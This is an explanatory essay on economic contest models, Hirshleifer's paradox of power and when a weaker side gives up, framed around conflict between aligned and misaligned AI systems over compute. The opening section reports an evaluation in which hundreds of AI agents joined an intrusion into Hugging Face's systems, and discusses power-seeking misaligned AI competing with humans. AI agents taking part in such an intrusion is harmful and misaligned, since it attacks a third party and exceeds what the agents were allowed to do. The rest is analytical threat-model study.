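# How decisive must a conflict be before the weaker side is eliminated? Contest models and AI conflict

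## What is decisiveness, and what does it mean to eliminate the weaker side?

Contest models are mathematical models, most of them from economics, of rivals who spend resources to win something they cannot all have. Economists use them to study wars, lawsuits, strikes, election campaigns and lobbying. In a conflict between unequal sides, whether the weaker side survives depends on the size of the gap in resources, on what the two sides are fighting over, and to a large degree on the *decisiveness* of the conflict, meaning how strongly an advantage in fighting effort becomes an advantage in outcome. A side with a quarter of its rival's resources can hold out and may even improve its position if decisiveness is low, but it may end with almost nothing if decisiveness is high.

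The question also matters to people who study AI risk, because aligned and misaligned AI systems may exist at the same time and both need *compute*, the processing power used to train and run them. An *aligned* system acts as the people responsible for it intend, while a *misaligned* one pursues other ends against them. Joseph Carlsmith argued in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that misaligned systems seeking power would have to compete for it with humans and with one another, and that humans might use aligned systems to detect and resist them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models competition between AI systems that give up part of their resources to serve humans and others that spend everything on replicating themselves. In this model, natural selection can preserve some alignment but too little for humans to survive. Lo and Zhao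 also cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents that stayed out were not necessarily aligned, but the episode shows that agents in a single evaluation can behave differently. Predicting which side would prevail therefore requires knowing both how many systems are aligned and how a side's share of compute affects its chance of winning.

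### Producing and fighting

In *The Dark Side of the Force*, the American economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished two ways of making a living: producing things and exchanging them, or taking what others have produced and stopping them from taking what is yours. He credited the distinction to Vilfredo Pareto and complained that economists had given nearly all their attention to production. He argued that taking has its own technology, just as farming does, and that a rational actor weighs taking against producing.

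Each side divides its resources R between productive effort E and fighting effort F, so that E + F = R. This notation comes from Heley's *The Paradox of Power* (2022), an informal restatement of a model that Hirshleifer had published under the same title. The two sides' productive efforts together determine their total income, and their fighting efforts determine how that income is divided. Because each side can capture what the other produces, this is a *common-pool contest*, and the pool shrinks whenever either side moves resources from production to fighting. In a *fixed-prize contest*, the two sides fight over something whose value does not depend on their efforts, such as an oil field or a government licence, and each side gives up the resources it uses to fight.

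### From effort to outcome

Both kinds of contest need a rule that turns fighting efforts into results. Economists call it a *contest success function*. The version in widest use, which Gordon Tullock introduced to study lobbying and which Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, carried over to conflict in general, depends only on the ratio of the two efforts:

p₁ / p₂ = (F₁ / F₂)^m

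Here p₁ and p₂ are the two sides' degrees of success, which add up to one, and the exponent m is the decisiveness of the conflict. Hirshleifer called m the "mass effect parameter", and writers in Tullock's tradition usually call it r or R. Suppose one side puts in twice its opponent's effort. At m = 0.5 its success is 58.6%. At m = 1 it is 66.7%, in proportion to effort. At m = 3 the odds are two cubed, or eight to one, and its success is 88.9%. If it puts in four times its opponent's effort, its success at the same three values of m is 66.7%, 80% and 98.5%. Only the ratio of efforts matters, so 20 soldiers against 10 fare as well as 2 million against 1 million.

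The exponent is easier to interpret as a measure of how little luck matters. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, report a derivation by the economist Hao Jia. If each side's effort is multiplied by a random factor and the side with the larger product wins, the ratio formula follows for a suitable distribution of the random factors, and a higher m corresponds to less noise. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the larger force always wins. Hirshleifer pointed out that the engineer Frederick Lanchester assumed this extreme case in his classic equations of combat. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, use the same formula for battles between a movement to restrict AI and a movement to let it replace human workers. Their parameter R, however, measures randomness and is the inverse of m, so an R of one third corresponds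 to an m of 3. This makes it easy to get the sign of an effect backwards when comparing the two literatures.

Decisiveness is also different from a built-in advantage. A defender behind walls may win more than half the time against an equal force. Garfinkel and Skaperdas represent this advantage by weighting each side's effort separately, which shifts the odds at equal effort without changing m. A conflict can heavily favour the defender and still be very decisive, meaning that small changes in the ratio of forces produce large changes in the result.

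The shape of the curve changes at m = 1. Suppose the opponent's effort stays at 100. At m = 1, a side's first 50 units of effort raise its success from zero to 33%, the next 50 raise it to 50%, and another 50 raise it to 60%. Returns to effort diminish throughout, as they do for any m up to 1. At m = 3, the first 50 units add only 11 percentage points, the next 50 add 39, and the 50 after those add 27. Returns increase up to an *inflection point* and then diminish. This point exists only if m is above 1. Hirshleifer located it at a success of (m − 1)/2m, which is one third for m = 3, and a side reaches it with about 79% of its opponent's effort. In a decisive conflict, a small effort by the weaker side therefore adds very little to its success, because it lies on the flat part of the curve.

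### A share, or a chance of everything

The percentage p₁ can be read in two ways. If p₁ is 80%, side 1 may receive 80% of the prize, as when a war ends with territory divided along a line of control, or it may have an 80% chance of taking the whole prize, as in a lawsuit that one party wins outright. Hirshleifer allowed both readings. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that they lead to the same choices under certain assumptions, mainly *risk neutrality*, which means that a side cares only about the average amount it receives. A risk-neutral side values a sure 20 out of 100 as much as a one-in-five chance of the full 100.

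Whether the weaker side receives a share of the prize or a chance of winning all of it makes a large difference to its survival. When m = 3 and its opponent exerts twice as much effort, a side that receives a share keeps a ninth of the prize, while a side that receives a chance loses everything in eight contests out of nine. If the prize includes what it needs to live, a single loss eliminates it. Risk neutrality is also a doubtful assumption about an actor in that position. A state, or an AI system that wants to go on existing, might well prefer a small certain share to a gamble with the same average, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas give risk aversion as one reason why adversaries settle. Much of the theory treats the two readings as interchangeable for convenience. This is mathematically sound for a single contest, but the readings must be distinguished when studying elimination.

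### How each side chooses

So far we have taken the efforts as given, but in the models each side chooses its own, knowing that the other does the same. A side's *best response* is the effort that gives it the highest income given its rival's effort. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of efforts that are best responses to each other, so neither side would gain by changing its effort alone.

In the common-pool model in Garfinkel and Skaperdas's survey, two sides fight over a pool of whatever resources they haven't spent on fighting. Suppose each side starts with 100 units and decisiveness, m, is 1. If both put 10 into fighting, the pool is 180 and they take 90 each. If side 1 instead raises its fighting effort to about 35, the pool shrinks to 155, but side 1 takes 78% of it, or about 121. Side 2's best response to 35 is about 49, and side 1's best response to 49 is almost 50. The Nash equilibrium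 is 50 each, which leaves each side with an income of 50, compared with 100 if neither had fought. In general, two equal sides put a fraction m/(m + 1) of their resources into fighting, which is a third at m = 0.5, half at m = 1 and three quarters at m = 3. Greater decisiveness therefore makes both sides poorer, even though neither gains on the other.

Peace is not an equilibrium under the ratio formula. Hirshleifer observed that if neither side fights, either one can raise its success from 50% to 100% with the smallest effort, so at least one will do so.

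In this example both sides divide their resources between producing and fighting, which makes it an *interior solution*. In a *corner solution* at least one side puts everything, or nothing, into fighting. A set of lecture notes, *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, works out such a case for a rich and a poor nation that fight over a fixed prize at m = 1. If the prize is worth 100 and both nations can afford it, each spends 25. Suppose instead that the poor nation owns 16 and the rich one 64, the four-to-one gap of the opening question. The poor nation would like to spend about 25 but has only 16, so it spends everything. The rich nation's best response is to spend 24, less than half of what it has. The poor nation then has a 40% chance of success, although its rival is four times as rich. Both sides choose only once here, and at the same time. The calculation changes when winnings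 carry over into the next round.

### Four things that elimination can mean

In contest models, "eliminating the weaker side" could mean any of four outcomes, which differ considerably in how much the weaker side loses.

The mildest form of elimination is the corner that the poor nation has just reached, where the weaker side puts all its resources into fighting. Caruso's *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict* derives a critical resource ratio (the richer side's starting resources divided by the poorer side's) beyond which this happens in Hirshleifer's common-pool model. The poorer side then produces nothing and lives on what it can take from its rival's output. This matters if one cares about what it would have made, but it still has an income, and the two sides' incomes may be less unequal than their starting resources were.

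The richer side can also gain in relative terms, so that the gap is wider after the conflict than before. This happens less often than one might think. *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) is named for the opposite result, in which poorer sides improve their relative position because they have more reason to fight hard. Hirshleifer found that the richer side pulls ahead only when decisiveness is high enough. A side that falls further behind in one conflict may still survive for a long time on a small income.

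Giving up, by contrast, is a choice to spend nothing on fighting, either always or with some probability. Under the ratio formula, a side that spends nothing loses everything at stake, and Hirshleifer showed that this formula has no equilibrium in which one side fights and the other reliably stays out. If the weaker side were sure to stay out, the stronger would cut its effort to almost nothing, which would give the weaker side a reason to fight. Because real opponents sometimes surrender, he considered this a defect and proposed a formula based on the difference between the two efforts, which leaves something to a side that does not resist. How much a side loses by surrendering also depends on the contest. A nation that abandons a fixed prize keeps what it already had, while a side that stops defending itself in a common-pool contest risks losing everything it produces.

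A side is eliminated in the full sense only when it goes extinct, meaning that its resources fall to zero or its income falls below its *viability minimum*, the lowest income at which it can survive. Hirshleifer traced the concern with viability to the economist Kenneth Boulding, who asked when a party to a conflict can guarantee its own survival. A side can go extinct because defeats accumulate. Hirshleifer (2000) argued in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* that each success makes further success easier, so one side is likely to dominate in the long run unless decisiveness is relatively low. A side can also go extinct without losing to anyone. The two equal sides in the example above each ended with 50 at the equilibrium, so if each had needed 60 to survive, both would have perished. Hirshleifer (1995) combined the two conditions in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, arguing that rivals with no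 authority above them can keep coexisting only if decisiveness is low enough and their incomes stay above the viability minimum.

Each of these four outcomes has its own threshold, and a conflict can cross one without crossing the others. A poorer side may put all its resources into fighting well before its rival starts to pull ahead, and it may fall behind without ever giving up. The thresholds also depend on the model's assumptions. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) replaces Hirshleifer's unified sides with groups whose members would each rather leave the fighting to the others. Coexistence then remains stable at levels of decisiveness where it collapses in Hirshleifer's model, though it becomes easier to disrupt as decisiveness rises.

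## Why does a poorer side often gain, and at what decisiveness does that stop?

A poorer side often gains on a richer one because fighting lowers total output, and a side that receives only a small share of that output loses little when it falls. In the simplest version of Hirshleifer's model, the richer side cannot widen its relative lead, however large that lead is, until decisiveness (m) exceeds 3. At much lower values of m, though, the poorer side may already have stopped producing anything, and it may be worse off than if nobody had fought.

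Caruso traces this common-pool model to a 1988 paper by Hirshleifer. In the simplest version, total income is the sum of the two productive efforts, I = E₁ + E₂, so a unit of production adds the same amount to the pool whichever side supplies it. The two sides don't have to be at war in the ordinary sense. In a passage that Caruso quotes, Hirshleifer described them as choosing a steady position between struggle and accommodation, so fighting effort, F, can represent a permanent army or a legal department as well as a military campaign.

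### Why the two incomes come out equal

Suppose m is 1, the richer side has 70 units and puts 25 into fighting, and the poorer side has 30 and puts in 10. The other 65 units go into production and form the pool, of which the richer side takes 46.4 and the poorer side 18.6. If the poorer side moves one more unit from production to fighting, the pool shrinks to 64, but its share grows enough to raise its income to 19.6. If the richer side makes the same move instead, its income falls to 46.2. It already holds most of the pool, so it bears most of the loss when the pool shrinks and has less left to win.

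The poorer side therefore keeps adding to its fighting effort. To see where it stops, compare the gain and the loss from moving one small unit into fighting. For side 1 the move raises its share by m·p₁p₂/F₁, which applies to the whole pool I. The loss is p₁, because side 1 would have kept only that fraction of the unit it no longer produces. Gain and loss balance when F₁ = m·p₂·I, and the same reasoning for side 2 gives F₂ = m·p₁·I. Dividing one by the other gives F₁/F₂ = p₂/p₁, so the side that fights more must have the smaller share. Under the ratio formula the side that fights more has the larger share. Both conditions can hold only if the efforts are equal, and since I is whatever the two sides have not spent on fighting, each effort is

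F₁ = F₂ = m(R₁ + R₂) / 2(1 + m)

Each side then receives half the pool, or (R₁ + R₂) / (2(1 + m)), however the resources were divided at the start. At m = 1, each side spends a quarter of the combined total on fighting, as in Caruso's survey. With 70 and 30 units, both spend 25 on fighting, the richer side produces 45 and the poorer side 5, and each ends with 25.

This is the *strong form* of the paradox of power, in which unequal resources lead to equal incomes. At least at m = 1, it does not depend on both sides choosing simultaneously. If one side commits first, its best choice is still a quarter of the combined resources, and so is the other side's best response.

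In this example, the poorer side gains only relative to its rival. It started with 30 and ended with 25, while the richer side fell from 70 to 25. Both would have been better off if neither had fought and each had kept its own output. Whether the poorer side gains in absolute terms depends on how poor it was. With 20 units against 60 at m = 1, it spends everything it has on fighting and breaks even, receiving exactly 20. If the richer side has more than three times as much at the same decisiveness, the poorer side ends up richer than it would have been in peace.

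Hirshleifer used the paradox to explain why political struggles so often redistribute income from rich to poor. Caruso also quotes him on wars in which smaller nations fought larger ones to a standstill, as in the recent case of Vietnam, and on poor nomadic tribes that preyed on richer cities and empires. These examples fit the mechanism because the richer side had more to lose by shifting its economy to fighting. But they are weak evidence for the model, because they are hand-picked and nobody has compared them with the small states that larger neighbours absorbed.

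### When the poorer side puts everything into fighting

The equal-effort solution requires the poorer side to be able to afford its half of the fighting. It can do so as long as m(R₁ + R₂) / 2(1 + m) is no more than R₂. Writing q for the resource ratio R₁/R₂, this condition becomes

q ≤ 1 + 2/m

At m = 1 the limit is a resource ratio of 3, the critical ratio in Caruso's survey. It falls quickly as conflict becomes more decisive, to 2 at m = 2 and 1.5 at m = 4. At m = 8 it is 1.25, so a side with four fifths of its rival's resources is just at the limit. A resource ratio of q reaches the limit at m = 2/(q − 1). With a four-to-one gap, the poorer side puts everything into fighting once m exceeds two thirds. That is a low level of decisiveness, at which a side that doubles its opponent's effort wins only about 61% of the prize.

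Caruso explains the corner by comparing the returns on production and fighting as the poorer side's endowment shrinks towards zero. The return on a unit of production is that side's share of the pool, which goes to zero along with its fighting effort. (The survey's text describes this return as turning negative, but its formula gives zero.) The return on a unit of fighting stays positive, because even a tiny force takes something from a rival's large output. A sufficiently poor side therefore has no reason to produce.

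Beyond the critical ratio, incomes are unequal but may still be less unequal than the starting resources. Caruso calls this the *weak form* of the paradox. For example, if the two sides start with 80 and 20 units and m = 1, the poorer side would like to put 25 into fighting but has only 20, so it uses all of it. The richer side's best reply is to put in 24.7, which leaves it producing 55.3. It keeps 30.6 of that and the poorer side takes 24.7, so the ratio between them falls from 4 to 1.24.

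In this example the poorer side produced nothing and still finished with more than the 20 units it started with, so it would reject an agreement under which both sides disarmed and each kept its own output. The conflict still cuts total income from 100 to 55.3. Hausken (2005) points out in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* that when sides fight over their own production, their combined income would always be higher if they never fought. Both would be better off if the richer side disarmed and handed over 10 units each period, leaving it with 70 and the poorer side with 30, but the model has no way to enforce such a bargain.

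The effect is even larger when one side is tiny. With 99 units against 1 at m = 1, the richer side does best by putting 9 units into fighting and 90 into production. The poorer side puts its single unit into fighting, takes a tenth of the pool, and ends with 9 units, nine times what it had. To halve that loss, the richer side would have to roughly double its fighting effort, and it would give up more production than it recovered. This result is hard to believe as a description of real conflicts. It comes from the ratio formula, which gives even a tiny force a share of the pool proportional to its fighting effort.

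### Where the richer side pulls ahead

The additive model can be used to calculate exactly how decisive a conflict must be before the richer side improves its relative position. The figures below come from an independent calculation based on Hirshleifer's assumptions, not from Hirshleifer's own work. At m = 1 the calculation reproduces the critical ratio of 3 in Caruso's survey, and the direction of the effect matches Hirshleifer's finding.

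Once the poorer side is at the corner, F₂ = R₂ and only the richer side still has a choice to make. Let x be its fighting effort as a multiple of the poorer side's entire resources, so that x = F₁/R₂. The pool consists of what the richer side produces, which in the same units is q − x. The balancing condition F₁ = m·p₂·I still holds for the richer side. Since p₂ = 1/(1 + x^m), it becomes

x^(m+1) + (1 + m)x = mq

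The ratio of the two incomes equals the ratio of the two shares, x^m, so solving the equation for x gives the outcome for given values of q and m. For q = 4 and m = 1 the equation is x² + 2x = 4, so x is about 1.24, as in the example above. The other values need a numerical solution. The following figures are for 80 units against 20.

| Decisiveness (m) | Richer side's fighting effort | Poorer side's fighting effort | Richer side's income | Poorer side's income | Income ratio |
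|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1 |
| 1 | 24.7 | 20 | 30.6 | 24.7 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 30.3 | 20 | 34.6 | 15.1 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 20 | 38.6 | 10.3 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 30.6 | 20 | 41.8 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 27.8 | 20 | 48.7 | 3.5 | 14 |

The weak form of the paradox holds as long as the income ratio is below the resource ratio, which is 4 here. It holds at m = 3 but not at m = 4, and stops holding at about m = 3.2.

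The richer side's fighting effort rises with decisiveness at first and then falls. At low m, an advantage in force brings little, so building a large one would be wasteful. At very high m, a small advantage is enough, so the richer side needs only to exceed the 20 units that the poorer side can muster and can return the rest of its resources to production. The richer side therefore grows richer at high decisiveness partly because it needs fewer resources to win.

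The lowest value of m at which a richer side can ever pull ahead also has an exact answer. At the changeover the income ratio equals the resource ratio, so x^m = q. Substituting x^m for q in the equation and dividing through by x gives

x^m − m·x^(m−1) + (1 + m) = 0

The left-hand side is positive where the paradox holds and negative where it fails. For m above 2, it is smallest at x = m − 1, where it equals (1 + m) − (m − 1)^(m−1). At m = 3 this minimum is 4 − 2² = 0. For any smaller m the expression stays positive, so the richer side cannot widen the ratio between the two sides, whatever their starting resources. At m = 3 the expression reaches zero only at x = 2, which corresponds to q = 2³ = 8. For example, a side with 80 units facing a side with 10 spends 20 on fighting and produces 60. The odds are eight to one, so the incomes are 53.3 and 6.7. Each side ends up with two thirds of what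 it had, which leaves the eight-to-one ratio unchanged.

The value of m needed to pull ahead is higher at other ratios. The table also shows two earlier thresholds, where the poorer side puts all its resources into fighting and where its income falls below its starting resources.

| Resource ratio | Poorer side puts everything into fighting above m = | Poorer side ends with less than it started with above m = | Richer side pulls ahead above m = |
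|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 0.29 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

As decisiveness rises, the poorer side always stops producing before it stops closing the gap with the richer side, because their incomes are exactly equal for as long as both produce. Between these two thresholds, the poorer side puts everything into fighting and still narrows the gap. In this model, then, a side that has put everything into fighting is not necessarily close to defeat.

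The threshold in the last column falls and then rises as inequality grows, with its minimum at eight to one. Two nearly equal sides need a very decisive conflict before the slightly richer one pulls ahead. At m = 4, the richer side pulls ahead only if its lead is between about 2.2 to one and 235 to one. When its lead is larger than that, it does best to fight with only a small fraction of its wealth. This leaves a very large pool, and even a tiny share of it is a large income for a very small side.

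The middle column may matter more than the last one for elimination, because a side that has to cover its running costs depends directly on its own income and only indirectly on its rival's. When the richer side starts with four times the resources, the poorer side ends up with more than it started with up to m = 1.4. At m = 3 it has lost half, even though the paradox of power still holds. If the poorer side's viability minimum were 12 out of its original 20, it would perish at a decisiveness where it is still the relative winner by Hirshleifer's criterion.

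In the model, the poorer side's income always equals F₁/m, the richer side's fighting effort divided by decisiveness, because the richer side's balancing condition is F₁ = m·p₂·I and p₂·I is the poorer side's income. In the four-to-one example, F₁ stays between 20 and about 31, so the poorer side's income falls roughly in proportion to 1/m once m is large. It is 3.5 at m = 8 and would be about 0.2 at m = 100, but it never reaches zero.

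The poorer side never stops fighting. At every level of decisiveness m, its income rises with its fighting effort up to a single peak, so it increases its effort until it reaches that peak or runs out of resources. If it could withdraw with its own resources intact, it might well give up at high decisiveness.

If the winner takes the whole pool, these incomes are only averages. At m = 3, the poorer side then has a 21% chance of getting 49 units and a 79% chance of getting nothing, which averages 10.3.

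A single-round model also does not show what happens when each side's income becomes its resources for the next round. *Continuing Conflict*, which turns the one-period model into a continuous struggle between two groups over renewable natural resources, finds the paradox "self-correcting". The static results at low decisiveness make this plausible, because a side that gains on its rival becomes less poor and so loses its special reason to fight.

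### When each side needs the other's production

The additive model treats the two sides' output as interchangeable. Hirshleifer's 1991 version allows for more than that, with a production function that Hirshleifer wrote as

I = A(E₁^(1/s) + E₂^(1/s))^s

Here A is overall productivity and s measures complementarity, the degree to which each side's work makes the other's more valuable. When s = 1 and A = 1, the function is simple addition. Hirshleifer had in mind trading nations, for which s rises as their economies become more closely linked.

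With s above 1, the first few units that the poorer side produces are worth a great deal, because its contribution is scarce. It therefore always keeps some resources in production, and the all-fighting corner disappears. The strong form of the paradox goes with it. Repeating the balancing argument with the new function gives

(F₁/F₂)^(m+1) = (E₁/E₂)^((s−1)/s)

so the side that produces more now also fights somewhat more, and earns more. At s = 2, m = 1 and a four-to-one gap, the poorer side puts about 73% of its resources into fighting, where it had put in everything before, and the richer side puts in 32%. The income ratio is 1.8, against 1.24 in the additive case. The richer side starts to pull ahead at an m of about 2.8, down from 3.2. Interdependence thus works slightly against the poorer side, though it leaves the general pattern in place.

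UCLA Economics' *Jack Hirshleifer*, a page in his memory, summarizes his work on conflict as finding that greater complementarity "does not systematically favor peace". In the equations, two equal sides each put a fraction m/(1 + m) into fighting, whatever the value of s. Complementarity increases the loss from taking a unit out of production, but it raises the value of the pool in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel.

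### When one side is better at producing, or at fighting

Sides can differ in productivity as well as resources. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1997), in *The Distribution of Income in the Presence of Appropriative Activities*, found that a side's share of total income tends to fall when it becomes more productive at useful work, but rises with its initial endowment. The endowment result fits the complementary case but not the additive model, in which a larger endowment leaves the share at one half until the poorer side reaches the corner.

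The finding about productivity follows from the same reasoning that explains why the poorer side fights hard. A side that produces a lot with each unit gives up more output when it moves a unit into fighting, so it fights less. Suppose both sides have 50 units, m is 1 and production is additive. If they are equally productive, each ends with 25. If side 1 becomes twice as productive, it cuts its fighting effort from 25 to 22, and side 2 raises its own to 31. The pool grows from 50 to 75, of which side 1 receives 31 and side 2 receives 44. Side 1 is better off than before, but about three quarters of the increase goes to side 2. Side 1 receives 41% of the pool at m = 1 and 37% at m = 3. Hausken notes that, as a typical result of such models, a side that is inefficient at production may put a larger fraction of its resources into fighting.

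The paradox of power weakens when the richer side is also better at fighting. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* represent a fighting advantage as a factor λ, the odds that side 1 would have if both sides made the same effort. In the common-pool model, a side with four times the resources needs a λ of 6 to pull ahead at decisiveness m = 1, about 3 at m = 2, and only 1.2 at m = 3. Superior weapons or skill can therefore substitute for decisiveness, so even a moderately decisive conflict can reverse the paradox if the richer side fights better.

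The poorer nation's reward does not depend on how poor it is, but according to the notes, the model has "virtually assumed" this, since λ does not vary with wealth. Richer sides are usually better equipped, because a rich nation can buy better aircraft as well as more of them. If each side's effectiveness grew with its resources, the poorer side would lose ground at lower values of m than those in the tables. How much lower depends on how steeply effectiveness rises with wealth, which the theory does not determine.

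### When the prize lies outside both sides

In the lecture notes, two nations fight over a fixed prize at decisiveness m = 1. If each has at least a quarter of the prize's value to spend, each makes an average net gain of a quarter of that value. With a prize of 100, a nation with 25 units and a nation with 1,000 both gain 25 on average. This is a kind of strong form of the paradox of power, but only for the winnings. The two nations end with an average of 50 and 1,025, so the richer one goes from having 40 times as much as the poorer one to having about 20 times as much.

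The rewards differ once the poorer nation has less than that to spend. In the earlier case of 16 units against 64, with a prize of 100, its average net gain is 24 and its rival's is 36. On average they end with 40 and 100 units, so the ratio between them falls from 4:1 to 2.5:1.

The paradox disappears completely if *both* nations are poor relative to the prize. If the prize is worth 1,000 and the nations still have 16 and 64, each does best to spend all it has. Their chances of winning are then one in five and four in five, and their net gains are 184 and 736. The gains have the same four-to-one ratio as the resources, which the notes call "scarcely paradoxical". Decisiveness is only 1 throughout. The poorer side's advantage came from the richer side holding resources back, which it stops doing when the prize is large enough.

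## When does the weaker side stop fighting altogether?

In a contest over a fixed prize, the weaker side begins to stay out of the fight once decisiveness (m) passes a threshold between 1 and 2, which is lower when the sides are more unequal. Giving up can be the better choice because a side that quits keeps what it already owned. With two sides and the ratio formula, the weaker side stays out only with some probability, which can exceed 99% if the sides are unequal enough. For it to stay out with certainty, there must be a different formula for success or a third contestant.

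The weaker side is the one for which the prize is worth less relative to its cost of effort, regardless of wealth. Let V₁ and V₂ be the prize's value to each side, measured in units of that side's own fighting effort, with V₁ the larger. A ratio of four to one can mean that side 1 wants the prize four times as much, or that both want it equally and side 1 pays a quarter as much for each unit of effort. For now, suppose both sides can afford whatever effort they choose.

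### Where fighting stops paying

Side 1's average gain is V₁p₁ − F₁, and side 2's is V₂p₂ − F₂. As in the common-pool model, one more small unit of effort raises side 1's chance of success by m·p₁p₂/F₁. That chance is now worth V₁ to it, and the unit costs 1. Gain and loss balance for the two sides when

F₁ = m·V₁·p₁·p₂ and F₂ = m·V₂·p₁·p₂

Each side therefore spends in proportion to what the prize is worth to it, and side 1's odds of winning are (V₁/V₂)^m. Suppose the prize is worth 400 to side 1 and 100 to side 2. At m = 1, side 1 spends 64 and side 2 spends 16. Side 1 wins four times out of five and gains 256 on average after subtracting its spending, while side 2 gains 4.

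Those 4 units are all that keeps side 2 in the contest. Its average gain, V₂p₂ − m·V₂·p₁·p₂, can be rewritten as V₂p₂(1 − m·p₁), which is negative if p₁ is greater than 1/m. Side 2 would then do better to spend nothing. Since p₁ is 1/(1 + (V₂/V₁)^m), it is willing to fight only if

m ≤ 1 + (V₂/V₁)^m

In *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, Nti (1999) established the necessary and sufficient condition for the contest to have a unique equilibrium in pure strategies, where each side chooses a single level of effort. The condition sets an upper limit on m, which is 2 when the stakes are equal, about 1.38 when one side's stake is twice the other's, 1.19 at four to one and 1.10 at eight to one. The limit approaches 1 as the gap grows.

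When m is 1 or less, a side never gives up, however outmatched it is, because returns to effort diminish from the start and a small effort is always worth making. When m is above 1, a side has to fight on a substantial scale or not at all. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) states that, with any number of contestants, one that fights must expect a share of at least (m − 1)/m, because a smaller share would be worth less than the effort needed to win it. At m = 1.5 the minimum is a third. The minimum is exactly twice the share at Hirshleifer's inflection point, so a side can be well past the point where returns stop increasing and still lose more by fighting than it gains.

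Nti also worked out how each side responds when the stakes change. If the prize becomes worth 200 to side 2 in the example above, side 1's effort rises to 89 and side 2's to 44. If it becomes worth 800 to side 1, side 1's effort rises to 79 and side 2's falls from 16 to 10. So a favourite that values the prize more makes its opponent reduce its effort well before the opponent would quit.

### Staying out some of the time

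Above the limit, side 2 can't just withdraw, because side 1 would then reduce its effort, and side 2 could win the prize with little effort. The equilibrium is instead in *mixed strategies*, in which at least one side chooses its effort at random, with fixed probabilities, so that its opponent can't exploit a predictable choice.

For m between the limit and 2, only the weaker side randomises. Side 1 chooses a definite effort, just high enough that side 2's best possible attack would break even. Side 2 either makes that attack or does nothing. Breaking even means that it wins with probability (m − 1)/m when it fights, so its effort is V₂(m − 1)/m. Side 1's effort must be (m − 1)^(−1/m) times as large to produce those odds. For side 1 to have no reason to spend less, side 2 must attack often enough, and the balancing condition gives the probability that it fights as

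(V₂/V₁) · (m − 1)^(−1/m)

This probability is exactly 1 at Nti's limit, so the weaker side begins to drop out gradually. The results below are for stakes of 400 and 100.

| Decisiveness (m) | Stronger side's effort | Weaker side's effort when it fights | Weaker side stays out | Weaker side's overall chance of winning | Average gains (stronger, weaker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44 | 11 | never | 33% | 222, 22 |
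| 1 | 64 | 16 | never | 20% | 256, 4 |
| 1.19 | 64 | 16 | never | 16% | 271, 0 |
| 1.3 | 58 | 23 | 37% | 14.6% | 283, 0 |
| 1.5 | 53 | 33 | 60% | 13.2% | 294, 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 75% | 12.5% | 300, 0 |

As m rises, the weaker side fights less often but spends more when it does. At m = 1.5 it stays out three times in five and otherwise spends 33, twice what it spent at m = 1. Its average gain is zero throughout this range, since it is indifferent between fighting and staying out.

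*The Optimal Accuracy Level in Asymmetric Contests* (Wang, 2010) constructs equilibria for unequal contestants at every level of decisiveness, and *Uniqueness of equilibrium in two-player asymmetric Tullock contests with intermediate discriminatory power* (Feng and Lu, 2017) examines whether the equilibrium in the middle range is unique. Wang studied designed contests, such as a procurement competition whose organiser can choose how accurately to judge entries. When the contestants differ enough in ability, there is a best level of accuracy, and it falls as the difference grows. Judging from the table, this is probably because accuracy beyond the threshold drives the weaker contestant out, which gives the stronger one less reason to exert itself.

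### Above a decisiveness of 2

Between Nti's limit and m = 2, the stronger side could instead make only a token effort and collect the prize whenever its opponent stays out. At m = 1.5 this would earn it 241 on average, compared with 294 from a serious effort. At m = 2 both options earn exactly 300, and at any higher m the token effort would earn more. Above m = 2, a definite effort by the stronger side is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and both sides must randomise.

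For two equal sides, the balancing condition also stops giving an equilibrium once m exceeds 2. If the prize is worth V to each, the condition gives each side an effort of m·V/4, so together they would spend more than the prize is worth. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, showed that a mixed-strategy equilibrium exists above that point and that the two sides do not, on average, spend more than the prize is worth. Alcalde and Dahm (2010), in *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, found a mixed-strategy equilibrium for sides whose valuations may differ, and each side's gains from it. In that equilibrium, when the stakes are equal, the two sides' average total spending equals the value of the prize and neither gains on average.

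An equilibrium for unequal sides can be built from the equal one. Let side 1 draw its effort from the distribution that two sides with stakes of V₂ would use. Side 2 then breaks even whether it fights or not. Let side 2 fight with probability V₂/V₁, and draw from the same distribution when it does. If side 1 makes an effort x that would beat a fighting opponent with probability p, its average gain is

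V₁(1 − V₂/V₁) + V₁(V₂/V₁)p − x = (V₁ − V₂) + (V₂p − x)

The last bracket is the payoff from x in the equal contest, which is never more than zero. Side 1 therefore can't earn more than V₁ − V₂, and it earns exactly that by staying with the distribution. *The weaker side stays out with probability 1 − V₂/V₁*, regardless of m. According to *On the uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium in the Tullock contest* (2024), a two-player contest of this kind has exactly one equilibrium in randomised strategies.

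In the winner-take-all limit, where the higher effort always wins, side 1 spends any amount between 0 and V₂ with equal likelihood, and side 2 does the same when it fights. With stakes of 400 and 100, the weaker side stays out 75% of the time and wins one contest in eight, the same as at m = 2. Raising m above 2 does not reduce the weaker side's chances any further. In the common-pool model of the last section, by contrast, a poorer side's income keeps falling toward zero as m rises.

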